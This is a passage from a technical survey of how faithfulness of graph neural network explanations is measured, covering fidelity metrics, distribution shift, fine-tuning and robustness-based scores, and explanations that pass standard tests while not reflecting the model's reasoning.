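| BA-2Motifs | Fid− | −0.036 | −0.052 | Low |

For the molecule, the GCN's confidence fell by 63 percentage points when it was given only the chemical pattern, but did not fall when it was given only the decoy. A nitro group has two edges, and a model trained on whole molecules never had to classify one by itself. The decoy does better on all four scores, although the margins on BA-2Motifs are tiny. These two graphs were hand-picked, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often. The GCN also classified only 81% of the test molecules correctly, so it may rely on the chemical pattern less than the answer key implies.

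Distribution shift can also give a bad explanation a good Fid− score. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu et al., 2023) describes a GNN that classifies a molecule as mutagenic because of its amino group. The GNN still predicts "mutagenic" when given only two harmless atoms from that molecule, a carbon and a chlorine, so this meaningless fragment gets a perfect Fid−.

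### Fine-tuning on the reduced graphs

If the trouble is that the model has never seen reduced graphs, researchers can train it on some. *GInX-Eval* adapts the remove-and-retrain test from image research to graphs, but continues training the existing GNN instead of starting over. The procedure needs the GNN, its training and test data, and an explanation for every graph in both sets:

1. Delete the top 10% of edges, by the explainer's ranking, from every training and test graph.
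2. Fine-tune the GNN on the reduced training graphs.
3. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on.

The score at each level $t$ is the error rate, so high values mean that the deleted edges carried information the model could not recover:

$$\mathrm{GInX}(t) = 1 - \mathrm{TestAcc}(t)$$

A second score, EdgeRank, rewards an explainer for putting the most informative edges first:

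$$\mathrm{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,0.8} (1 - t)\,\big[\mathrm{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \mathrm{GInX}(t)\big]$$

Suppose the error rate starts at 5% and ends at 30% for two explainers. With the first, it reaches 25% after one deletion and 30% after two, so EdgeRank is $1 \times 0.20 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.245$. With the second, it stays at 5% after one deletion and rises to 30% after two, so EdgeRank is $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$.

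#### Evidence that the shift is real

The clearest evidence comes from BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset whose graphs contain either house or grid motifs. The ground-truth explanation marks about 6.5% of the edges. The researchers compared it with a random ranking and with an inverse ranking, which puts every edge outside the motifs first. Deleting edges by the inverse ranking shouldn't hurt a model that relies on the motifs, but accuracy fell unless the model was fine-tuned. With fine-tuning, deleting the motif edges still lowered accuracy sharply after the first 10%. The inverse ranking's drop without fine-tuning therefore came from the altered graphs rather than from lost evidence.

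#### Disagreement with answer keys and between datasets

*GInX-Eval* also ranks explainers by ordinary faithfulness, its version of Fid− in which higher is better, and compares the rankings across six graph-classification datasets. Five of the datasets have ground-truth explanations, but on four of them the ground truth itself had a faithfulness of only about 0.5. A random ranking scored highest on BA-2Motifs, and the inverse ranking scored by far the highest on MNISTbin, a set of handwritten zeros and ones turned into graphs.

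Besides distribution shift, differences in explanation size could also explain these results. The researchers cut the real explainers' selections to ten edges but kept the reference rankings at full size. On MNISTbin, the answer key marks about 24% of the edges, so the inverse explanation contains the other 76%, and keeping that much of a graph preserves most predictions regardless of which edges are kept.

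The comparison among real explainers is fairer because they all selected ten edges. The top three explainers were not the same on every dataset. GradCAM and Occlusion (deleting one part at a time) scored well on four datasets but not on BA-2Motifs or BBBP, a set of molecules. On every dataset except Benzene, the top three also changed when the researchers set edge weights to zero instead of deleting the edges.

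#### A random ranking that ties with the answer key

After fine-tuning, deleting edges in random order did more damage than following the rankings from GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer. But on every dataset with ground-truth explanations except Benzene, random deletion also did about as much damage as deleting the ground-truth explanation. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did about as much damage as both. Random deletion removes a few motif edges early, and losing a few is often enough to destroy the motif, so the test leaves good explainers little room to do better than chance.

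Randomly deleting edges also reduced accuracy only slightly on the real datasets. On MUTAG, deleting half of each molecule's edges lowered it from about 91% to 85%.

Evaluating one explainer takes ten rounds of fine-tuning, each repeated with five random seeds. On Benzene, one round for a GIN took 159 seconds, so the full evaluation would take about 2.2 hours. *GInX-Eval* presents the procedure as a way to check metrics and ground-truth explanations, but too slow for routine use.

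### Whether a fine-tuned model is still the one being explained

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but an explanation is supposed to describe the original model. In the earlier example, a paper has eight neighbors of class $c$, and the model needs any three of them. Deleting six links leaves two neighbors, and the original model changes its prediction, so the six links were necessary to it. A model fine-tuned on papers with links deleted this way can learn that two neighbors are enough. Its accuracy then stays the same, so by this test the six links look uninformative.

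Both results are correct, but they measure different things. The drop after fine-tuning shows whether the remaining graph still contains enough information to predict the class, while the drop without fine-tuning reflects the original model's behavior mixed with the effect of the shift. Someone checking why a deployed model flagged a particular transaction needs the drop without fine-tuning, and someone looking for informative structures in molecules might prefer the drop after it.

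If an explainer deletes different parts of the graph for different classes, a fine-tuned model may also learn to predict the class from what is missing. *GInX-Eval* reports a related leak on MUTAG. When 90% of the edges were masked in the order given by the ground-truth explanations, accuracy fell by 28% if the edges were deleted but by only 10% if they stayed in the graph with a weight of zero. The fine-tuned model evidently still got information from the zero-weight edges.

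Checking that the fine-tuned model makes the same predictions as the original on complete graphs would help, but the two models could still have learned different rules, as models with identical predictions did on BA-2Motifs.

### Removing a few edges at random

Zheng and colleagues leave the model alone, partly because researchers often have no way to retrain the model they want to explain. They change the graphs less instead. Let $E_\alpha(\cdot)$ be a random sample that includes each edge with probability $\alpha$, and let $y_i$ be the true class of node or graph $i$. Their robust versions of the two scores are

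$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(S_i))_{y_i}\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G_i \setminus S_i))_{y_i}\big]$$

The modified Fid+ deletes a random fraction $\alpha_1$ of the explanation, and the modified Fid− keeps the explanation plus a random fraction $\alpha_2$ of the rest of the graph. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives ordinary Fid+ and Fid−. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ leaves the graph unchanged, which avoids any distribution shift but makes every score zero. Zheng and colleagues use $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, and average over 50 random samples.

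For a node with 12 edges and a three-edge explanation, the first test deletes each explanation edge with probability 0.1. It deletes 0.3 edges on average, and none in 73% of the samples ($0.9^3$). The second test deletes an average of 0.9 edges from the other nine. Because both tests delete so few edges, nearly every altered graph looks like a real one.

#### Correlation with the answer key

To test the scores, Zheng and colleagues altered ground-truth explanations by removing up to 90% of the correct edges and adding up to 90% of the incorrect ones. They then checked whether the scores ranked the altered explanations correctly by edit distance, the number of edges by which an explanation differs from the ground truth. Ideally, Fid+ falls as edit distance grows, giving a Spearman correlation of −1, and Fid− rises, giving a correlation of 1.

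| Model | Dataset | Fid+ | Robust Fid+ | Fid− | Robust Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN | Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN | BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN | MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN | Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN | BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
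| GIN | MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The robust scores are almost perfect in seven of the eight rows, while ordinary fidelity is unreliable in most. But the test is easier than it looks, because each correlation covers six levels of damage with a fixed amount of added noise, and each level is an average over ten explanations. Telling two real explainers apart can be much harder than detecting when an explanation has lost 70% of its correct edges.

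In the remaining row, GIN on Tree-Grid, all the scores rank the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalizes poorly on this task because its designers intended it for classifying whole graphs. Yet this GIN classified 97% of the test nodes correctly. It may have learned to recognize the nodes without using the planted grid. If so, the ground-truth explanations would not describe how the model works, and they would deserve low scores.

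#### Choosing the sampling rates

The results depend on the choice of $\alpha$. With the GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fid+ had the wrong sign once $\alpha_1$ exceeded 0.2, which could be seen because Tree-Cycles has ground-truth explanations. ogbn-arxiv has none, so nobody could check whether 0.1 is a good choice there.

Small deletions also work poorly when evidence is redundant. If an explanation for the paper with eight neighbors marks all eight links and the test deletes each with probability 0.1, at least six must be deleted before the prediction changes. This happens about once in 43,000 samples, so the complete explanation gets nearly the same Fid+ as an empty one, at least if the score counts changed predictions. Raising $\alpha_1$ to 0.9 would reveal the difference, but it would also produce unfamiliar graphs again.

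The method takes 4 to 17 times as long as ordinary fidelity. For a GCN on MUTAG, the time rose from 57 to 302 seconds. The method still favors large explanations, which Zheng and colleagues call an inherent limitation.

### Perturbing everything outside the explanation

Fang and colleagues instead reason that if an explanation contains everything that matters, an attacker who can change only the rest of the graph should find it hard to change the prediction. They first define an explanation's quality as the smallest number of edges an attacker would have to add or delete outside it to change the prediction. Finding that number is often impractical, and for a very good explanation no successful attack may exist.

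The metric OAR (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness) uses random changes instead. It holds the explanation fixed, adds and deletes edges elsewhere at random, and runs the unchanged GNN on each altered graph $G'_k$. The explanation is good if the average output stays close to the original.

Random changes can also produce unnatural graphs, such as a molecule with a broken carbon ring. Fang and colleagues therefore train a second network, a variational graph auto-encoder, to compress the dataset's graphs and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar graphs well and strange ones badly, so its error $L(G'_k)$ estimates how unusual an altered graph is. The average gives unusual graphs less weight:

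$$\bar{f} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f(G'_k)_c}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k \propto \frac{1}{L(G'_k)}$$

Suppose the GNN gives class $c$ a probability of 0.82 on the original graph and 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20 on three altered graphs. The plain average over the altered graphs is 0.59. If the third graph is chemically impossible and the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the weighted average is 0.73, much closer to the original 0.82.

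#### Agreement with recall

Fang and colleagues ranked six explainers by recall, the share of the answer key's edges that each one found, and counted how many of the 15 pairs of explainers each metric put in the same order. They call the result Kendall's $\tau$, but they report the share of pairs that agree, so chance gives 0.5 rather than 0. The table converts these shares back into numbers of pairs. DSE is an earlier metric that uses a generative model to fill in the missing part of the graph, and SimOAR is a simpler version of OAR.

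| Dataset | Plain removal | DSE | OAR | SimOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic) | 11 | 11 | 15 | 14 |
| TR3 (synthetic) | 10 | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| MNIST-sp (handwritten digits) | 5 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| Mutagenicity | 11 | 10 | 15 | 12 |

Random guessing would get 7.5 pairs wrong on average. Plain removal did worse than that on the handwritten digits and only moderately well elsewhere, while OAR got at most one pair wrong. DSE did no better than plain removal overall. A generative model picks up coincidences in the data. In Mutagenicity, for example, molecules with chlorine tend to have an amino group, so when the model is given a harmless chlorine fragment, it tends to add the toxic amino group that the explanation missed.

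Testing OAR against recall may make OAR look better than it is, because both give a perfect score to an explanation that marks the whole graph. Recall ignores edges marked by mistake, and OAR's attacker has nothing left to change. Comparing explanations of equal size reduces this problem.

#### The simplified version

Training the auto-encoder took 93.7% of OAR's running time on 70,000 handwritten digits. SimOAR leaves it out and changes only a small share of the edges, assuming that a lightly altered graph is rarely unlike those the model was trained on. On Mutagenicity, plain removal took 0.13 milliseconds per graph, SimOAR 0.96 and OAR 1.78.

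Fang and colleagues recommend SimOAR over OAR, partly because it doesn't require trusting a second black-box model. But SimOAR makes only small changes to the graph, so it has the same weakness as robust fidelity. If a prediction has enough redundant support, a few random deletions won't alter it, and even an empty explanation will look robust.

### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts masked, then scores explanations with a cap on how much of the input is removed. Because the random masks don't depend on any explainer, one fine-tuned model can be used to evaluate all of them, and an explainer's choice of what to remove can't reveal the class during fine-tuning. The cap keeps the test inputs similar to the ones the model saw during fine-tuning.

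The objection about changed weights still applies, though less strongly. Random masking doesn't single out the edges under test, so the model is less likely to learn a substitute for them in particular. It may still learn to rely on more of the input than the original model did.

*F-Fidelity* tests its metric by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an explainer's output, which gives a series of explainers with a known order. The metric recovered that order more consistently than earlier metrics did. The order is only certain if the original explainer was faithful, since adding noise to a bad explanation may not make it worse. *F-Fidelity* also argues that, given a faithful explainer, the scores can reveal how large the true explanation is, which would help with choosing the sparsity. The experiments cover images, time series and text, so they don't show how well the method works on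 graphs.

### Explanations as a guide for training new models

Zhang and colleagues use distribution shift, which is a problem for the other methods, as their test. They reason that a pattern that causes the class should stay predictive when the data changes, so a new model that relies mainly on that pattern should do better on unfamiliar graphs.

They first turn an explainer's output into one representative pattern, the connected subgraph it marks most often, and mark every match in the training graphs. Then they train a new GNN with a penalty for depending on the unmarked nodes:

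$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{c} y_c \log \hat{y}_c + \lambda \sum_{v} \Big( a_v \sum_{c} \nabla_v \log \hat{y}_c \Big)^2$$

The first term is the usual training loss. In the second, $a_v$ is 1 for an unmarked node and 0 for a marked one, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to that node's features. Finally, they compare the guided model with an unguided one on graphs that differ from the training data, for instance heavier molecules:

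$$\mathrm{EGS} = \frac{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \mathrm{Perf}_{\text{unguided}}}{\mathrm{Perf}_{\text{unguided}}} \times 100\%$$

If guidance raises accuracy on the shifted graphs from 80% to 84%, the explanation-generalization score (EGS) is 5%.

The experiments used 11,200 trained models across four datasets, four GNN architectures and eight explainers. In the main results, guidance from the answer key helped in every case, by 0.01% to 10.58%. But Zhang and colleagues trained on one quarter of the data range, tested on each of the other three, and reported the best result, which makes positive scores more likely even if guidance has no effect. With GIN, the answer key still had negative scores for two of the four training ranges on Fluoride-Carbonyl.

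On TRIANGLE, a synthetic dataset, many explainers scored zero because their representative pattern had shrunk to a three-node path, which matches almost anywhere in a graph. Every node therefore counted as marked, so the penalty vanished and the guided model was the same as the unguided one. On MUTAG, most explainers helped, but less than the ground-truth explanations did.

EGS also measures something other than faithfulness. The network that solved BA-2Motifs by counting links had learned a shortcut, and a faithful explanation would mark that shortcut. A new model trained on the shortcut would probably fail when the number of links changed. EGS would then give the explanation a low score even though it was faithful to the original model.

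### Light adaptation in self-explaining models

Self-interpretable GNNs produce their own explanations by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1, then classify the weighted graph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when such a model receives its own explanation as input, it often gives some edges different weights than before.

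They trace this to message passing. The model scores an edge from the representations of its two nodes, and those representations change when the surrounding edges get weaker. On BA-2Motifs, the edges of the planted motif mostly keep their scores, while the scores of some other edges change a lot. This shows directly that reducing a graph can change what a GNN computes about the remaining parts, even when no edge is deleted outright.

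Tai and colleagues use the instability to clean up explanations. If $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are an edge's scores on the two passes, the corrected score is

$$\tilde{m} = \max\!\big(0,\ (1 - \eta\,|m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|)\, m^{(1)}\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, an edge that falls from 0.8 to 0.3 ends up at 0.4, below an edge that stays at 0.7. The correction improved agreement with the answer key in all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets.

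Corrected explanations also differ slightly from the inputs the model was trained on. To adjust for this, the researchers froze the parts of the model that choose edges and compute representations, and fine-tuned only the final classifier for ten epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy improved in 15 of the 16 cases and was already 100% in the other. For CAL, one of the four models, accuracy on BA-2Motifs rose from 92.2% to 99.8%. A model can therefore do badly on an explanation that contains the evidence it needs, simply because its final classifier wasn't trained on such inputs.

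The benefit can't all come from curing the shift, however. CAL had an accuracy of only 91.9% before anyone corrected its explanations, so the ten epochs also repaired a weakness that was there from the start. The effect on Fid− was mixed as well. These are six of the 16 cases, in percent:

| Model and dataset | Original | Corrected | Corrected and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, BA-2Motifs | 2.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
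| CAL, Benzene | 4.97 | 4.90 | 3.79 |
| GSAT, Benzene | 1.80 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| GAT, Benzene | 2.06 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| GAT, Mutagenicity | 0.37 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| SMGNN, Mutagenicity | 1.72 | 1.28 | 1.59 |

Fine-tuning improved Fid− in the first three rows and made it slightly worse in the others. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Tai and colleagues believe that distribution shift and redundant edges explain the mixed results. The accuracy figures support the idea that poor scores can reflect weak generalization, but the Fid− figures don't show that light fine-tuning reliably fixes those scores.

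### Large node-classification graphs

None of these results comes from a graph like ogbn-arxiv:

| Work | Which model receives the altered graphs | Data in the main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| *GInX-Eval* | A copy fine-tuned for each explainer and each level of deletion | Whole-graph classification |
| Zheng and colleagues | The original | Whole-graph classification, and nodes in two synthetic graphs |
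| Fang and colleagues | The original | Whole-graph classification, with a node-classification test in an appendix |
| *F-Fidelity* | A copy fine-tuned on random masks | Images, time series and text |
| Zhang and colleagues | A new model for each explainer | Whole-graph classification |
| Tai and colleagues | The original, with and without a fine-tuned classifier | Whole-graph classification |

Applying the fine-tuning methods to ogbn-arxiv would require changes to the methods as well as computing time. Each molecule is a separate graph, so deleting its top-ranked edges doesn't affect other molecules, but papers in ogbn-arxiv share a single graph, where the same citation can be important for one paper and irrelevant for its neighbor. Researchers would therefore have to cut out and reduce a separate neighborhood for each of the roughly 91,000 training papers. The pattern-matching step in EGS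 has no obvious equivalent, because a citation network has no recurring fragment like a nitro group.

Robust fidelity would be the easiest to apply because it needs no training. For 300 papers at one selection size, it would take 30,300 model runs instead of 900.

The shift may also be milder in a citation network than in a molecule. Half a carbon ring is chemically impossible, but papers with three links are common, and the training data for a GNN trained on ogbn-arxiv probably includes many of them. Reduced neighborhoods could still be unusual in other ways, for instance if a famous paper loses nearly all its citations. Researchers could estimate the effect without ground-truth explanations by comparing the GNN's accuracy on papers that naturally have three links with its accuracy on similar papers randomly cut down to three. A large gap would suggest that the removal itself reduces accuracy,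 although some of the gap could come from losing the information in the removed citations.

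## When a high score does not mean a faithful explanation

Fidelity would have problems even if GNNs handled reduced graphs as reliably as complete ones. Two researchers can correctly test the same explanation of the same prediction and get opposite results because they removed different things. A model can also produce explanations that pass the usual tests but have nothing to do with how it classifies.

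### Passing one metric and failing another

Paper T, from the small citation graph, ends up with the number 0.55 and gets the machine-learning label because that is above 0.5. Suppose an explainer marks only the link T–A. Two other links can affect T, and there are several ways to test whether T–A is enough without them:

| Links deleted | T's final number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | Machine learning |
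| A–C and T–B | 0.550 | Machine learning |
| Only A–C | 0.500 | Other |
| Only T–B | 0.625 | Machine learning |

Fid− deletes everything outside the explanation, which leaves T's number unchanged, so the explanation gets a perfect score. But the deleted links A–C and T–B both matter to T. Their effects happen to cancel when both are deleted, while deleting only A–C changes the label.

Averaging over random deletions may not expose the problem. If each of the two links has a 50% chance of being kept, the average drop is −0.006, which looks negligible, but the average is 0.031 if we ignore the signs.

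Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that such disagreements can be as large as the scale allows. They write the existing metrics in a common form:

$$\mathrm{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_C}\big[d(f(G), f(G'))\big]$$

$R$ is the explanation, and $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. The sufficiency test draws its altered graphs from $p_R$, and all of them contain the explanation. The graphs drawn from $p_C$ contain everything outside the explanation. In this form, Fid− is a sufficiency test with a single altered graph. If some change outside the explanation can flip the prediction, a perfect Fid− gives no information about the score on another sufficiency metric that does not use that graph.

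Commonly used metrics differ in what they remove. The unfaithfulness score in GraphXAI sets unmarked features to zero, while Fid− also deletes unmarked edges. Suppose a GNN ignores all features and assigns a paper to machine learning if it has more than ten links. An explainer marks three of a paper's 12 links. Zeroing features doesn't change the prediction, so the explanation gets a perfect unfaithfulness score. Deleting the other nine links does change it, so the explanation fails on Fid−. The Fid− result is correct, because three links are not enough for this model to assign the paper to machine learning.

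The choice of $d$ usually matters less. If two measures are zero only for identical outputs and are computed on the same altered graphs, the same explanations will be perfect under both. Scores based on the probability of only one class are an exception.

Azzolin and colleagues also compared three GNNs that produce their own explanations, using a synthetic dataset with planted motifs. Which model scored as most faithful depended on the altered graphs used to measure faithfulness. On data like the training data, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 with one set of altered graphs, but LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84 with the other. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the experiment is weak evidence that rankings change, though the mathematical argument doesn't depend on it.

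A fidelity report should therefore state which altered graphs it used and how it compared the outputs. Azzolin and colleagues point out that a bank could otherwise secretly choose settings that make its explanations of loan decisions look faithful. The problem extends beyond graphs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that fidelity metrics for image explanations don't all measure the same thing.

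### Irrelevant links that Fid+ ignores

An explainer can add useless links to a good explanation without lowering its Fid+. Azzolin and colleagues demonstrate this with a one-layer GNN on a chain of nodes. Only the link between the first two nodes can affect the prediction for the first node. One explanation marks that link, and another marks every link in the chain. Deleting the links in either explanation leaves the first node with no neighbors, so both get the same Fid+.

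Robust Fid+, which deletes each marked link with a fixed probability, has the same flaw. If that probability is 0.1, the test deletes the one relevant link 10% of the time, no matter how many irrelevant links the explanation contains.

Azzolin and colleagues suggest deleting a fixed number of marked links instead. If the test deletes one link, it always removes the relevant link from the one-link explanation, but only one time in ten from an explanation that also has nine irrelevant links. The number of deletions shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph. Suppose an explanation has one relevant and one irrelevant link, and the test deletes as many marked links as 10% of the graph's total. If the graph has ten links, the test deletes one marked link, which is the relevant one half the time. If the graph has 20 links, it deletes both. The researchers avoid this dependence by setting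 the number from the average graph size in the dataset.

They tested the idea on explanations from GSAT, first keeping the top 30% of links and then the top 90%. Robust Fid+, where higher is better, rose slightly from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

Comparing explainers at equal sparsity doesn't show how many of the marked links are useless, so a report should also state how many links each necessity test deleted.

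### When perfect faithfulness is uninformative

Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient, meaning that no change outside it affects the model's output, and strictly necessary, meaning that every change inside it does.

For paper T, deleting any one of the edges T–A, A–C and T–B changes the final number. A strictly sufficient explanation must therefore include all three, which make up T's whole computation graph, so it shows only that the model used every edge available to it.

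The same thing happens with any injective GNN, one that always gives different outputs for different neighborhoods. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if the tests only remove parts of the graph, the only strictly faithful explanation for a node is its full $k$-hop neighborhood. This neighborhood depends on the graph and the number of layers but not on the learned weights, so two models with the same number of layers would get the same explanation even if they were trained for different tasks. For a two-layer GNN on ogbn-arxiv, the explanation would contain about 190 neighboring papers, by the earlier rough estimate.

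GNNs that average over neighbors are not injective, because different neighborhoods can have the same average. For example, paper T's number was the same with and without A–C and T–B. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover the baseline GCN on ogbn-arxiv. It also doesn't cover scores that count changes in the predicted class, because a small change in probability often doesn't change the class.

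Researchers can avoid the problem by settling for explanations that are small and fairly faithful, which is another reason to report their size. An explanation with ten links and a score slightly below perfect may be far more useful than one with 190 links and a perfect score.

Self-explaining GNNs could in theory do better. An extractor selects a subgraph, and a classifier is supposed to receive only that subgraph. A small explanation can be strictly faithful if the classifier uses nothing else and the extractor keeps selecting the same subgraph when the rest of the graph changes. In practice, information from the rest of the graph leaks into the classifier, for instance because the extractor gives links outside the subgraph a low weight instead of zero. Forcing those weights to zero can ruin training. On one synthetic dataset, it lowered GSAT's accuracy from 92% to 53%. According to Azzolin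 and colleagues, *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* found that the classifiers in popular models seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to the models' own explanations.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

A self-explaining GNN can also be accurate while producing small explanations that are unrelated to how it makes its predictions. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node with no links. A graph is in class 1 if it has more blue nodes than red ones, and in class 0 otherwise.

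Every graph has a green and a violet node, so their presence doesn't indicate the class. But the extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for class 0 and the violet node for class 1. The classifier only has to learn which class each color stands for. The model then classifies every graph correctly while giving an irrelevant node as its explanation. Swapping the two colors would work equally well.

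Azzolin and colleagues prove that five kinds of self-explaining GNN can reach the best possible value of their training objective this way. Training therefore does not favor faithful explanations over unfaithful ones.

#### Why the usual tests miss them

Suppose a graph has six red nodes, four blue nodes and one green node, and the model predicts class 0 and gives the green node as its explanation. If the classifier receives neither signal, it gives each class a probability of 0.5.

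| Test | Red and blue nodes left | Prediction | Verdict on the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the green node (Fid−) | 0 and 0 | Class 0 | Sufficient |
| Remove only the green node (Fid+) | 6 and 4 | 0.5 for each class | Necessary |
| Delete random links (robust Fid−) | 6 and 4 | Class 0 | Sufficient |
| Delete only the red nodes | 0 and 4 | Class 1 | Not sufficient |

The green node passes Fid− because zero red nodes and zero blue nodes is a tie, and the model assigns ties to class 0. It passes Fid+ because the classifier depends on the signal. Deleting links can't expose the problem, since the model only counts nodes. The last test exposes it, but none of the standard metrics includes that test.

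Azzolin and colleagues tested how often this happens with trained models by deliberately teaching three kinds of GNN to give irrelevant explanations. They added a term to the training objective that pushed the scores of chosen nodes toward 1 and all other scores toward 0. The chosen nodes included background pixels in handwritten digits and punctuation marks in sentences. The models learned the false explanations almost perfectly in 11 of 12 cases, and accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points.

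Since these explanations are known to be false, a good metric should reject all of them. The researchers counted a sufficiency test as a rejection if any of up to 50 altered graphs changed the predicted class. For necessity, they counted a rejection if any altered graph left it unchanged. The table shows the percentage that each metric rejected for one of the models, SMGNN:

| Dataset | Fid− | Fid+ | Swapping the rest of the graph | Counterfactual fidelity | Robust Fid− | EST |
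|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 48 |
| Sentences | 8 | 44 | 14 | 23 | 4 | 54 |
| MUTAG | 59 | 5 | 99 | 55 | 72 | 96 |
| Handwritten digits | 88 | 58 | 99 | 92 | 99 | 100 |

The swap test replaces everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. Counterfactual fidelity uses the extractor's raw scores to alter the explanation and the rest of the graph together. Every established metric missed most of the false explanations on at least one dataset.

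#### The extension sufficiency test

The last column is the metric that Azzolin and colleagues propose, the extension sufficiency test (EST). It considers every graph that contains the explanation and is part of the original graph, and reports the largest change in output:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

For paper T and the explanation T–A, Fid− was 0, but EST would be 0.075, the change from deleting only T–B. EST takes the maximum change, so effects in opposite directions don't cancel.

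Testing every such graph would take too long, so EST tests a sample. It still missed about half the false explanations on RBGV and the sentences. A larger sample helps with RBGV-like failures. In one experiment, EST's rejection rate reached about 65%, while the other metrics either didn't improve or leveled off at about 17%. EST's advantage over Fid−, which has only one altered graph to test, therefore doesn't come only from making more attempts.

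A metric could reject every false explanation by rejecting all explanations, including faithful ones. The swap test and counterfactual fidelity reject some explanations that contain all the relevant information, while EST accepted them. But EST can also reject a faithful explanation if one of its altered graphs makes the model's output unreliable. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a false explanation. EST also cannot detect unnecessary links or nodes, so an explanation that contains the whole graph always gets a perfect score.

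#### Models trained without manipulation

False explanations also appeared when nobody planted them. On RBGV, GSAT classified every graph correctly, but EST rejected 59% of its explanations, while Fid− rejected only 12% and robust Fid− only 6%. On images of handwritten digits, SMGNN often marked the background instead of the digit, and EST rejected nearly all of those explanations.

Other models did not fail this way. GSAT marked the digits themselves, and EST rejected just 2% of its explanations. Azzolin and colleagues had tuned the models to give small explanations, which probably made this failure more likely. These rates may therefore not apply to models with the usual settings.

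GNNExplainer and similar methods explain a trained GNN whose classifier never sees the explanation, so the model can't use the explanation as a code for the label. Their scores can still mislead when a metric tests only one kind of change. Azzolin and colleagues say their findings carry over to node classification, giving the example of a node whose class depends on its neighbors' colors, but they ran no experiments on a citation network.

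A report on a self-explaining GNN should state whether the tests changed both nodes and links, whether they removed only part of what lies outside the explanation, and how many altered graphs they tried. It should give the largest change as well as the average.

### Deleting a link or silencing its message

Researchers who agree on which links to remove can still remove them in different ways. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes structural deletion from message suppression. Structural deletion takes the link out of the graph, and the GNN recalculates everything that depends on the links, such as how many neighbors a node has. Message suppression leaves the link in place but sets the message it carries to zero.

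In their example, a node has three neighbors, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose messages each have a weight of 1/3. Deleting the links to $a$ and $b$ leaves one neighbor, so the weight of $c$'s message rises to 1. If we silence $a$ and $b$ instead, the node still has three neighbors, so the weight of $c$'s message stays at 1/3.

Suppose the three messages are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the model's output is their weighted sum:

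| Treatment of $a$ and $b$ | Weight of $c$'s message | Output | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1/3 | 0.5 | |
| Links deleted | 1 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Messages silenced | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two methods disagree on whether the links to $a$ and $b$ support the prediction or count against it. The removed messages contribute nothing under either method, so the whole difference comes from the surviving message, $(1 - 1/3) \times 0.9 = 0.6$. This is also why removing the link between papers T and B could either raise T's number to 0.625 or lower it to 0.356.

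#### Which GNNs are affected

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that both methods give the same output for a GNN if adding a message of zero makes no difference, removing a link doesn't change the weights of the remaining messages, and the final step depends only on the nodes' representations.

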